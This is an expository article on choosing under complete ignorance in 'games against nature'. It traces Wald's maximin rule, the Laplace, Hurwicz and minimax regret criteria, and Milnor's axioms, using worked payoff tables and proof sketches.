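# Games against nature: choosing under complete ignorance, from Wald to Milnor and Luce and Raiffa

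## The decision table and Wald's maximin rule

A game against nature is a decision in which the outcome depends on an unknown state of the world and the person deciding has no probabilities for the states. Decision theorists picture it as a game between the decision maker and "Nature", which determines the state but, unlike an ordinary opponent, has no interest in the result. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought this picture into statistics in the 1940s, along with the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is the least bad. There are several alternatives to Wald's rule, one of them much older, and the rules often lead to different choices in the same problem. In the early 1950s the mathematician John Milnor worked out which basic principles each rule satisfies and proved that no rule satisfies all of them. Planners still use the rules when nobody can assign credible probabilities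 to future events.

### Acts, states and payoffs

Suppose a trader has room for one crate of goods on a seaside stall tomorrow. Sun hats sell well in sun and not at all in rain. Umbrellas do the opposite and have a lower profit margin.

| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sun hats | 4 | 0 |
| Umbrellas | 0 | 2 |

Each row of this decision table is an act open to the trader, and each column is a state of nature, a way the world may be that the trader cannot control. The number where a row and a column cross is the payoff. Payoffs here are not sums of money but utilities in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). On this scale, a person who knows the odds always prefers the gamble with the higher expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. So a certain payoff of 2 is as good to the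 trader as a fair coin toss between 4 and 0. Much of the later argument relies on this property to average payoffs over a coin toss.

A trader with a trustworthy forecast could compare average payoffs. At even odds of sun, hats average 2 and umbrellas average 1, so the trader would choose hats. Decision theorists call choosing with known probabilities decision under risk. Under complete ignorance, the trader can still list the states but knows nothing about how likely either of them is.

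In *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, the Polish-American statistician Jerzy Neyman (1962) gives an example that shows why a statistician might want to work without prior probabilities. A large buyer is inspecting batches of shoes. Bayes' formula would give the probability that a batch is bad, given a sample, but only if the buyer first assigned a probability to each possible number of defects before inspecting any shoes. Neyman saw no way to get these prior probabilities. The defects in a batch from San Francisco probably have nothing to do with those in a batch from New York, and he thought it far-fetched to treat both as draws from a single distribution. Wald belonged to the same school, which held that a probability had to be something like a long-run frequency.

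A completely ignorant trader can still rule out some acts. If sunglasses would pay 3 in sun and 0 in rain, hats do at least as well in both states and better in one, so hats dominate sunglasses. Hats and umbrellas are both undominated. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls respect for dominance a "close to universally accepted" requirement, but adds that there is no clearly best way to choose among undominated acts.

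The trader also has more than two options. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage describes choosing between two detective stories in a rental library and points out that he can also flip a coin. A choice left to a chance device with known probabilities is a mixed act. Savage observes that statisticians who insist on random samples are already expressing a preference for mixed acts.

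### How Wald came to the rule

Wald trained as a geometer in Vienna and lost his post at an economic research institute there after the Nazi takeover of 1938. He reached the United States the same year and soon moved to Columbia University (Schneeweiss 2005, *Abraham Wald*). In 1939 he published "Contributions to the Theory of Statistical Estimation and Testing Hypotheses", which treated estimation and hypothesis testing as a single kind of decision. Schneeweiss finds that the paper already contained the main concepts of the later theory, though some had different names.

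One of them was the weight function, which records how bad each possible error is. According to *From Wald to Savage*, by the historian of economics Nicola Giocoli (2011), Wald held that choosing its shape was not a task for mathematics or statistics. Often the natural measure is money. The other was risk, which here means a rule's expected loss in a given state, not what it means in "decision under risk". A statistician chooses a rule for turning data into an action before seeing the data. Suppose a buyer inspects twenty pairs from each lot and rejects the lot if more than two are defective. Given the true number of defects in the lot, sampling theory gives the chance that this rule leads to the wrong verdict. The rule's risk in that state is this chance multiplied by the weight of the error.

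Computing a risk takes no prior, since it assumes a state and asks how the rule would fare there. But a lenient rule has low risk when the lot is good and high risk when it is bad, and a strict rule the reverse. The statistician therefore ends up where the trader was, with a table of rules against states and no probabilities for the columns. Wald's suggestion was to choose the rule whose largest risk is smallest, which is the minimax rule. In payoffs the same rule goes by the name of maximin. If the loss is simply the payoff with its sign reversed, the act with the smallest maximum loss is the act with the highest minimum payoff, and in symbols one picks the act *a* that attains

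max over *a* of [ min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*) ],

where *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of act *a* in state *s*.

Wald explained his reasoning a little further in his Notre Dame lectures, *On the Principles of Statistical Inference* (1942). His first principle was never to use a rule when another is uniformly better, and he thought nobody could seriously object to it. But many rules satisfy this principle. Wald doubted that anyone could meaningfully weight the states by prior confidence to choose among these rules, so he defined the "best" rule as the one with the least maximum risk. In its favor, he noted that under certain conditions this rule has the same risk in every state, so its user knows exactly how much risk a decision carries. He conceded that any definition of "best" would remain "to a certain extent, arbitrary".

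Up to this point, the problem involved no opponent. Von Neumann had proved the central theorem about two-person games in 1928, but how much it influenced Wald in 1939 is disputed, according to the biography published by the University of St Andrews. Giocoli says that Wald knew von Neumann's work well before leaving Europe. The influence became explicit after *Theory of Games* appeared in 1944. In *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945), Wald recast the statistical problem as a zero-sum game, in which each player gains what the other loses. The experimenter picks a decision rule, Nature picks the true state, and the risk is the experimenter's loss.

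Wald took five more years to develop the general theory. His 1949 article, *Statistical Decision Functions*, obtained the main results from assumptions much weaker than before, so that they covered most of the problems in the statistical literature. His book of the same name followed in 1950. By then he included in risk both the expected loss from a wrong decision and the expected cost of the experiment. He had begun to think hard about that cost during the war, when a US Navy captain complained that statisticians' tests of naval shells used far too many of them. Wald died in an air crash in December 1950.

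### A guarantee of 4/3

Hats and umbrellas each guarantee the trader 0. If the trader instead chooses hats with probability *p* and umbrellas otherwise, the expected payoff is 4*p* in sun and 2(1 − *p*) in rain. A fair coin gives 2 in sun and 1 in rain, which raises the minimum expected payoff from 0 to 1. This minimum is highest at *p* = 1/3, where the two expressions are equal and the trader expects 4/3 in either weather. A higher *p* reduces the expected payoff in rain, and a lower *p* reduces it in sun.

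To see the same table from Nature's side, suppose the trader did have a prior, with probability *q* for sun. Hats would then average 4*q* and umbrellas 2(1 − *q*), and the trader would choose whichever was larger. The better act averages 4 at *q* = 1 and 2 at *q* = 1/2. Its average is lowest at *q* = 1/3, where both acts average 4/3. This is the least favourable prior, the one that makes the trader's best average payoff as small as possible.

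An act's worst payoff can never exceed its average over the states, whatever the weights. Under the prior of 1/3 no act, mixed or pure, averages more than 4/3, so none can guarantee more than that. The mixture with *p* = 1/3 guarantees exactly 4/3, so the two answers agree. Von Neumann proved that in any finite table, once mixed acts are allowed, the highest payoff an act can guarantee equals the average payoff of the best response to the least favourable prior. With pure acts alone the two can differ. Here the trader can guarantee only 0, but if Nature must choose certain sun or certain rain, the trader's best response pays at least 2.

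For two acts and two states Savage gives formulas, which in terms of payoffs run as follows. Let the first act pay *a* and *b* and the second *c* and *d*, with *a* and *d* both larger than *b* and *c*. Then

- the probability of the first act is (*d* − *c*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*),
- the least favourable probability of the first state is (*d* − *b*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*),
- the guaranteed payoff is (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*).

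The stall's numbers give 2/6, 2/6 and 8/6. (That the first two agree is an accident of this table, in which *b* and *c* are both 0.)

Statisticians call an act with the highest expected payoff under some prior a Bayes solution for that prior. The trader's mixture is a Bayes solution for the least favourable prior, and Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, minimax solutions in statistics are too. The converse is false, since hats alone and umbrellas alone are also Bayes solutions against a one-third chance of sun, but each guarantees nothing. In 1947 Wald also proved the complete class theorem: for any decision rule that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well in every state.

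Wald distrusted priors but built his theory around them because they helped him prove theorems. They also help in finding minimax rules, since one can guess a least favourable prior, compute the best response to it, and check whether any state yields a worse result than the average under that prior. Giocoli quotes Wald's 1950 statement that priors appear "merely as mathematical tools" and that nothing in the theory assumes one exists.

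### Nature is not an opponent

In a real zero-sum game there is a good argument for playing maximin. According to Savage, each player knows that an intelligent opponent can hold him to a certain amount, and that a careless choice may let the opponent do even better. If a rival trader controlled the weather, the rival would bring sun one day in three, and nothing on the stall could then average more than 4/3.

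The actual weather has no such plan. The mixture still guarantees an average of 4/3, because it averages that in both sun and rain, however the weather is determined. But the trader no longer has a reason not to hope for more. If the sun shines nine days in ten, hats average 3.6, and a trader who sticks to the mixture gives up well over half of that.

Tossing a coin is also less useful against nature. It conceals the trader's plans from a rival, but the weather does not depend on those plans. Here the coin only evens out the expected payoffs, and once it has landed, the trader owns one crate or the other, with a worst case of 0 again. Savage notes that for anyone who has probabilities for the states, a mixture can never have a higher expected payoff than the best option in it, since an average cannot exceed all its terms.

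On page 27 of the 1950 book, in the passage Giocoli quotes, Wald admits that one can hardly say Nature wishes to maximize the experimenter's risk. But since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, he continues, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did wish this. This defence is modest but incomplete, because not knowing what Nature will choose is just as compatible with a friendly Nature as with a hostile one. To justify assuming the worst, one needs a further premise, for instance that a guarantee matters more than anything one might gain by going without it, and Wald did not argue for one.

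Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group, wrote that Wald always "frankly put the rule forward without any motivation". This is slightly unfair, since Wald did make a point about constant risk in his 1942 lectures, but that argument is weak. A crate of newspapers that pays 1 in any weather has a constant payoff, yet the mixture of hats and umbrellas does better in both states. Constant risk is useful because people know how much risk they are running, but the amount may still be larger than necessary.

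Savage tried to supply a better motivation for the minimax rule, though he called it far from satisfactory. Suppose the largest possible loss under the minimax act is small, while other acts could lose many times as much. If someone with a tip urges one of those other acts, the cautious person can reply that the minimax act limits him to a small loss and the recommended act does not. Savage thought such cases were common in statistics, because an inexpensive observation often reduces the largest possible loss. His argument does not assume a hostile Nature, but it does not support the rule when the largest possible loss under the minimax act is itself large.

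He had in mind a different measure of loss, the shortfall from the best payoff available in the state that obtains, and he thought the complaint about a malevolent Nature did not apply to the rule in that form. He considered Wald's version, with loss as negative payoff, untenable, and illustrated why with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one has a payoff of −1 in either case. Using it has a payoff of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. The maximin choice is to throw it away. Now suppose a free test catches 99 percent of defective ladders and never fails a sound one. Using the ladder only if it passes yields 1 when it is sound and, when it is defective, an expected 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09. That is worse than −1, so an owner who follows maximin ignores the test and throws away even a ladder that has passed it. This cannot happen in the problems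 Wald regarded as typical, where the right decision in each state has zero loss and the two measures therefore coincide. They differ for the ladder because the best available payoff when it is defective is −1.

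## Four criteria, four different choices

In the ladder problem, maximin leads to a different choice than a rule that measures each payoff against the best one available. By the early 1950s, decision theorists were discussing two more criteria, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. All four criteria can lead to different choices in a single small table of payoffs.

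| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5/4 | 0 | 2 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Someone using the Laplace criterion treats the four states as equally likely and chooses A1, which has the highest average payoff. Someone using maximin chooses A2, the only act whose payoff is never 0. The Hurwicz criterion scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, with weight α on the best. A2 scores 1 for every α, while A1 scores 2α, A4 3α and A3 4α, so the choice is A3 whenever α exceeds 1/4.

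The fourth criterion is minimax regret. The regret of an act in a state is the best payoff available in that state minus the payoff of the act. The best payoffs in the four states are 2, 4, 1 and 1, which gives these regrets:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

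The choice is now A4, whose payoff is within 1 of the best in every state, though it is never the best. No act in the table dominates another, so dominance rules none of them out. Four people could agree on every payoff and on how little they know about the states, and still each choose a different act.

Even if mixed acts are allowed, no mixture does better than any of these four choices by the criterion that selects it. But a fair coin toss between A1 and A3 has expected payoffs of 1, 3, 0 and 1/2, which match A4's in three states and beat it in the fourth. Its largest regret is 1, the same as A4's. Savage allowed for such ties and insisted that the decision maker then discard any dominated act. A follower of Savage who could mix acts would therefore drop A4 and toss a coin between A1 and A3.

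### What maximin ignores

Suppose one act gives 0 in the first state and 100 in the second, and another gives 1 in both. Maximin selects the certain 1, and would do so even if the 100 were a million. The diminishing value of extra money cannot justify this choice, because the payoffs are utilities and already account for it. On that scale, a certain 1 is exactly as good as a 1 percent chance of 100. Someone who assigned a probability to the second state would therefore take the certain 1 only if that probability were 1 percent or less. A follower of maximin acts as if it were that low, without assigning any probability.

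Luce and Raiffa (1957) explain in *Individual decision making under uncertainty* that a player in a game can reduce the uncertainty by assuming that the other players will do whatever seems to serve their own ends. That assumption doesn't help against Nature. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) list maximin as useful for people in charge of health, security or safety. That is plausible where the low payoffs are disasters and the higher ones differ little. In the example with 0 and 100, the low payoffs are not disasters and the higher ones differ a lot.

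### Laplace and insufficient reason

The Laplace criterion is much older than the others. It rests on the principle of insufficient reason: if nothing suggests that one of several mutually exclusive events is more likely than another, one should treat them all as equally probable. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, traces the principle to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* of 1713 and to Laplace. With *n* states, the score of an act is

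(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*,

where *u*₁ is its payoff in the first state, and so on. The problem then becomes an ordinary decision under risk.

Repeated throws of a die support the principle. Sinn accepts that economic decisions can rarely be checked this way, and defends the principle differently, starting from an argument Howard Raiffa published in 1961. An urn holds black and white balls in an unknown ratio, and a player wins $100 by naming the colour of the ball drawn. People usually offer less for this game than for the same game with an urn they know to be half black. Raiffa lets a coin pick the colour. If the share of black balls is *b*, the player now wins with probability ½*b* + ½(1 − *b*), which is ½ whatever *b* is. Players with no favourite colour typically say the coin makes no difference to what they would pay. If so, they should pay as much for the unknown urn as for the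 known one.

Sinn extends this to any number of states. Shifting A1's payoffs, (2, 2, 0, 1), one place at a time gives (2, 0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 2, 0). Sinn argues that a completely ignorant person must be indifferent among the four rows, since any preference would reveal a belief that some state is more plausible than another. Now suppose a lottery picks one of the four rows at random, with equal chances. Whichever state occurs, the result is 2 with probability 1/2, and 1 or 0 with probability 1/4 each, for an average of 5/4. If replacing a row in a lottery with an equally good one never changes the lottery's value, A1 must be worth the same as this lottery, and its Laplace score of 5/4 is correct.

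A follower of maximin can reject the replacement step. Under maximin, the acts (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, but a fair coin toss between them is better than either because it gives an expected 1/2 in both states. A lottery between two different rows can therefore be worth more than one whose prizes are both the same row. Sinn calls the independence principle behind this step "almost universally accepted". The principle is certainly hard to fault when all the probabilities are known, but someone who values a coin toss as protection against ignorance has a reason to reject it here. The proof will therefore not persuade anyone who already accepts Wald's case for mixing.

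Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, says the most influential objection is a different one, that the result depends on how one divides up the states. For example, the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert divided two tosses of a coin into three cases (heads on the first toss, tails then heads, tails twice) and put the chance of at least one head at 2/3 instead of 3/4.

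### Hurwicz and the two extremes

Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for work on mechanism design, proposed his criterion in February 1951 in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. The score of an act *a* is

*H*(*a*) = α × (best payoff of *a*) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff of *a*),

where the decision maker chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the criterion is the same as maximin. At α = 1 only the best payoff counts. A higher α therefore means more optimism, though some writers attach α to the worst payoff instead. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) does both, with α on the worst case in the text and on the best in the formula.

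A person can find their α by imagining an act that pays 1 in one state and 0 in another, then deciding what certain payoff would be just as good. The act scores α, so that certain payoff equals α. For the trader with one crate, hats alone score 4α, and the maximin mixture of hats and umbrellas scores 4/3. A trader with an α above 1/3 should therefore stock hats rather than randomize.

The criterion is attractive because it keeps some of maximin's caution while also considering what an act might gain. It ranks the act that pays 0 or 100 above the act that always pays 1 for any α above 1/100. But nothing in the decision table helps to choose α, and two equally ignorant people can disagree about it without either making a mistake.

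According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz was less interested in this formula than in the whole class of rules that depend only on the best and worst payoffs. Another rule in the class might use weights that vary with the gap between the two. All such rules ignore the other payoffs. Suppose there are 100 states. One act yields 0 in the first state and 1 in the other 99, and another yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the other 99. Both score α, so the criterion ranks them equally, although most people would surely prefer the act that yields 1 in 99 states.

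Under complete ignorance, however, it is hard to justify preferring the act that pays 0 in the first state and 1 in the other 99. Each act's payoff is constant across those 99 states, so one could describe them as a single state, "not the first". The acts then become (0, 1) and (1, 0), and an ignorant person has no reason to favour either. Preferring the act with 99 chances means counting states, which amounts to using the Laplace criterion.

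This reply does not work for (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). They also have the same score, but the first act is at least as good in every state and better in the second, however likely that state is. A follower of Hurwicz can avoid choosing the dominated act by breaking ties as Savage did, discarding any dominated act among those that share the top score, though the score alone does not show that the act is dominated.

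### Savage and the cost of missing the best act

Savage put forward minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Wald's work. Sinn also credits the economist Jürg Niehans, who had published the principle in 1948. Savage claimed little originality for himself. He had thought the idea was Wald's until Wald disowned it in conversation, calling it Savage's invention and saying that he was tentatively sympathetic. Savage also avoided the word "regret" and wrote "loss", because a person may never find out which state obtained. In symbols, the regret of act *a* in state *s* is

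*r*(*a*, *s*) = [ max over *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*) ] − *u*(*a*, *s*),

where *b* ranges over all the available acts, and one picks the act whose largest *r* is smallest.

The ladder, with −1 for buying a new one and −10 or 1 for using the old one, shows why one might measure loss this way. Suppose this time that the free test is wrong 10 percent of the time, whichever state obtains. Using the ladder only if it passes then pays 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9 when it is defective and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 when it is sound. Maximin still leads the owner to throw the ladder away whatever the test shows, because −1 is better than −1.9. The regrets look quite different:

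| Act | Defective | Sound | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Use the old ladder | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Follow the test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Among these three acts, minimax regret leads the owner to follow the test. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, but this does not affect the maximin choice, because the owner ends up with −1, which is no worse than what the owner would get if the ladder were defective.

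This does not fully solve the problem of ignored evidence. If the owner can also use a chance device, the largest expected regret is lowest, at 2/3, when the owner follows the test with probability 20/27 and otherwise throws the ladder away whatever the result. So the owner still ignores a free and fairly reliable test about a quarter of the time. Sadler reports in *Minimax and the value of information* (2015) that Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw that led Savage to reject maximin.

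The two rules also give the trader different mixtures. Stocking umbrellas on a sunny day means missing out on 4, and stocking hats on a rainy day means missing out on 2. The trader minimises the largest expected regret by picking hats with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 under maximin. Hats are more likely under the regret rule because the trader can miss out on more on a sunny day.

Savage also applied the rule to groups, such as juries, that must act together although their members disagree about the probabilities. The members share the same utilities, and none of them is ignorant, since each has his or her own probabilities. Each member can work out how far a proposed act falls short of the act that he or she thinks best. Savage suggested choosing the act for which the largest of these shortfalls is smallest. If four people were each certain of a different state in the four-act table,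 they would choose A4, which is nobody's first choice but falls short by at most 1 in each person's opinion. Savage called this procedure "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence however many members hold it.

A single person who uses minimax regret has a similar problem, since a far-fetched state can have as much influence as a likely one. Savage, writing in the early 1950s, imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. With a stake of 1, the largest regret is 1 whether the person takes the bet or refuses it, and 1/2 if they toss a fair coin to decide. Someone using minimax regret would therefore toss a coin over a bet that Savage expected his readers to think plainly bad. Someone using maximin would refuse the bet, but would also refuse the opposite bet, which he thought readers would consider a very sound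 investment.

Regret also depends on which other acts are available. Suppose we add A5 to the four-act table, with a payoff of 5 in state 1 and 0 in the others. The best payoff in state 1 rises from 2 to 5, so the regret of every original act in that state rises by 3.

| Act | Largest regret without A5 | Largest regret with A5 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 3 |
| A2 | 3 | 4 |
| A3 | 2 | 5 |
| A4 | 1 | 4 |
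| A5 | – | 4 |

If we ignore mixed acts, adding A5 moves the choice from A4 to A1. The decision maker does not choose A5 and has learned nothing about the states from its addition, yet now prefers a different one of the old acts. This cannot happen under the other three criteria, because each act's score depends only on its own payoffs. A new act may rank first, but the old ones stay in the same order. Sinn writes that the dependence on other acts "does not seem very convincing".

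One can defend minimax regret for people who have to answer for their decisions, and TU Delft suggests it for elected politicians. Once A5 is available, a minister who chooses A4 can expect questions about the missed 5 if state 1 obtains. But that blame is part of the outcome and belongs in the payoffs, so adding A5 also changes the payoffs of the old acts. Any of the four criteria could then lead to a different choice among those acts. Anyone who agrees with Savage that the loss matters even if nobody finds out about it also can't use this defence.

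## Milnor's axioms and what they prove

Adding A5 to the four-act table forced someone using minimax regret to switch from A4 to A1. That looks like a fault, but the other criteria have faults too, and a fair comparison must check all four against the same conditions. Milnor listed such conditions in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. He published the work in 1954 in *Decision Processes*, a collection of papers from a 1952 seminar in Santa Monica. Suppes (1955), in a review, found the book uneven but called Milnor's results definitive.

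### Ten conditions on a ranking

Milnor's axioms concern the way a criterion ranks the acts in a table.

- Ordering: the ranking covers every pair of acts, allows ties, and is transitive.
- Symmetry: the order and labels of the acts and states make no difference.
- Strong domination: an act with a higher payoff in every state ranks higher.
- Continuity: if the payoffs in a series of tables approach those in a final table, and one act never ranks below another in the series, it does not rank below it in the final table.
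- Linearity: multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change the ranking.
- Row adjunction: adding a new act does not change the ranking of the old ones.
- Column linearity: adding the same amount to every payoff in one state does not change the ranking.
- Column duplication: listing a state twice does not change the ranking.
- Convexity: if two acts tie, an even mixture of them ranks at least as high as either.
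- Special row adjunction: row adjunction holds for any new act that does not beat all the old acts in some state.

Linearity is hard to object to, because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Convexity means that someone who finds two acts equally good does not mind tossing a coin to choose between them, as Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) put it in *Characterizing cautious choice*. The four criteria compare as follows, with α above 0 for Hurwicz.

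| Axiom | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong domination | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Row adjunction | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Column linearity | yes | no | no | yes |
| Column duplication | no | yes | yes | yes |
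| Convexity | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Special row adjunction | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Milnor also proved that a few of these axioms are enough to single out each criterion. Ordering, symmetry and strong domination are on all four lists. The rest of each list is

- for Laplace, row adjunction and column linearity;
- for maximin, continuity, row adjunction, column duplication and convexity;
- for Hurwicz, continuity, row adjunction, column duplication and linearity;
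- for minimax regret, continuity, column linearity, column duplication, convexity and special row adjunction.

Anyone who accepts every axiom on a list has to use that criterion (in Hurwicz's case, with some value of α). Counting violations is not much help in choosing between them, since Laplace, maximin and minimax regret each break exactly one axiom. It matters more which one. The slides from TU Delft treat row adjunction as particularly important, column linearity as less so and column duplication as not important at all, and on that basis favour Laplace. (They also list column duplication among the axioms that all the criteria obey, which is a mistake, as the next example shows.)

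### Splitting a state and paying a bonus

Suppose that state 2 in the four-act table is a flood, and that someone splits it into two states, a flood on an even date and a flood on an odd date. Each act has the same payoff on either date. The Laplace criterion now averages over five states. A1, with payoffs of 2, 2, 0 and 1 in the original states, averages 7/5. A3, which has a payoff of 4 in a flood and 0 otherwise, averages 8/5. The other two acts average 1 and 7/5, so the choice moves from A1 to A3, even though splitting the state added no information about floods.

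Suppose that in the four-state problem the decision maker receives a bonus of 10 in states 3 and 4, whichever act they choose. The worst payoffs of the four acts become 2, 1, 0 and 1, so the maximin choice moves from A2 to A1. The choice under Hurwicz's rule also becomes A1 for every α below 1. Yet the bonus has not changed the difference between the payoffs of any two acts in any state.

A follower of maximin can reply that A2 was attractive because it was the only act that yielded anything in state 3. Once the bonus gives every act a good payoff there, protection against state 3 has no value, and the danger lies in states 1 and 2. This reply is reasonable for someone who wants a guarantee above all, but it will not convince anyone who already doubted the guarantee's value.

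Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, think column linearity has little intuitive appeal. They follow the statistician Herman Chernoff and replace it with an independence axiom. The axiom concerns a choice that takes effect only if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, some fixed act is carried out, whatever the decision maker chose. The axiom requires the decision maker to rank the acts as they would without the coin. Otherwise a person could plan to take A1 if the coin landed heads, see it land heads, and then want A2. In the table, the coin halves every payoff and adds the same amount to every act in a given state, which is much like paying a bonus. So the independence axiom rules out maximin for nearly the same reason as column linearity does, but the reason is easier to appreciate.

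### How the proofs work

A3 and A4, with payoffs (0, 4, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0), illustrate the proof for Laplace. Row adjunction lets us compare them without the other acts. Column linearity lets us subtract 3 from both payoffs in state 2, which leaves (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). These differ only in which state gives 1, so they tie by symmetry, and therefore A3 and A4 tie too. Repeated subtraction and reordering can reduce any two acts with the same average to identical rows, so they also tie. If one act has a higher average than another, it ties with an act that gives a fixed amount more than the other in every state, so by strong domination it is preferred.

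Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, notes that Chernoff derived the Laplace criterion using a weaker condition than row adjunction, but he also needed convexity and a stricter dominance principle. His condition lets new acts displace an old choice only if at least one of the new acts is chosen. Minimax regret violates even this weaker condition, because adding A5 displaces A4 even though A5 is not chosen.

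The proof for maximin has three steps. The first is to show that the order of an act's payoffs does not matter. If (5, 2, 7) ranked above (2, 5, 7), swapping the labels of the first two states would reverse the ranking, which would violate symmetry. So the two acts tie, and by row adjunction they still tie when other acts are added to the table. A series of such swaps can produce any reordering.

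The second step shows that only the best and worst payoffs matter. Call the worst *m* and the best *M*. By symmetry, (*m*, *M*) and (*M*, *m*) tie. Listing the second state twice turns them into (*m*, *M*, *M*) and (*M*, *m*, *m*), and column duplication preserves the tie. Since order does not matter, (*M*, *m*, *m*) also ties with (*m*, *m*, *M*). Hence

(*m*, *m*, *M*) ties with (*m*, *M*, *M*).

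An act with payoffs (*m*, *x*, *M*), where *x* lies between *m* and *M*, is at least as good as (*m*, *m*, *M*) in every state and no better than (*m*, *M*, *M*) in any. Strong domination and continuity together imply that it cannot rank below the first or above the second. Since those two acts tie with each other, it ties with both, and the middle payoff does not affect its rank.

This result is useful well beyond maximin. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz had a rather inelegant first version at the end of 1951, with axioms he credited to Chernoff, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later helped him clean it up. The idea behind it, as Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) explain in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, is that a completely ignorant person should not presuppose a fixed list of states. Assigning equal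 probabilities requires such a list.

The last step uses convexity to show that the best payoff does not matter either. The acts (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) tie, and their even mixture is (0, ½, ½). By convexity, the mixture ranks at least as high as (0, 0, 1). It cannot rank higher, because its worst payoff is also 0 and its best is only ½. Lowering the best payoff from 1 to ½ therefore makes no difference, and neither does halving it again and again. By continuity, an act with a worst payoff of 0 is then worth no more than a certain 0, so the ranking depends only on the worst payoff.

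Someone using Hurwicz's criterion rejects this last step. The acts (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) each score α, while their mixture scores α/2, which is lower for every positive α. It is strange to find two acts equally good but prefer either one to letting a coin choose between them. The person does so because they are optimistic about the states but not about the coin, since its odds are known.

Milnor's axioms for the Hurwicz criterion include linearity instead of convexity. Let α be the certain payoff that is as good as an act with a worst payoff of 0 and a best of 1. By linearity, we can multiply all these payoffs by *M* − *m* and add *m*, so an act with extremes *m* and *M* is as good as a certain α(*M* − *m*) + *m*. This equals α*M* + (1 − α)*m*, the Hurwicz score. Arrow and Hurwicz's result, which *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes as a strong argument for this criterion,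 is an equally strong argument for maximin, or for any other rule that uses only the two extremes and never ranks an act lower when they rise. Deriving the weighted average also requires linearity.

The proof for minimax regret starts by subtracting the best payoff in each state from every payoff in that state, which column linearity allows. The best payoff in each state is now 0, and the other entries are regrets with a minus sign. The maximin proof needs extra acts, and special row adjunction permits adding any act that never pays more than 0. This is enough to run the maximin proof on the new table, so minimax regret is maximin applied to these negative regrets.

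### Why no criterion satisfies all ten

Milnor's theorem about the Laplace criterion implies that the ten axioms conflict. A criterion that satisfied all of them would have to be the Laplace criterion, which violates column duplication.

By symmetry, (0, 1) ties with (1, 0). Listing the second state twice gives a tie between (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and reordering the payoffs of (1, 0, 0) gives a tie between (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Subtracting 1 from both payoffs in the second state gives a tie between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so an extra 1 in the third state doesn't change an act's ranking. By column linearity, this holds whatever payoffs the two acts share in the other states, and by symmetry it holds for every state. So (0, 0, 0) ties with (1, 0, 0), which ties with (1, 1, 0), which ties with (1, 1, 1). But (1, 1, 1) pays more than (0, 0, 0) in every state, so it should rank higher by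 strong domination.

This argument uses only ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction, column linearity and column duplication. Few people would want to give up any of the first three, so one of the last three has to be dropped. Any two of the last three are consistent with the first three. Laplace's criterion satisfies row adjunction and column linearity, maximin and Hurwicz satisfy row adjunction and column duplication, and minimax regret satisfies column linearity and column duplication.

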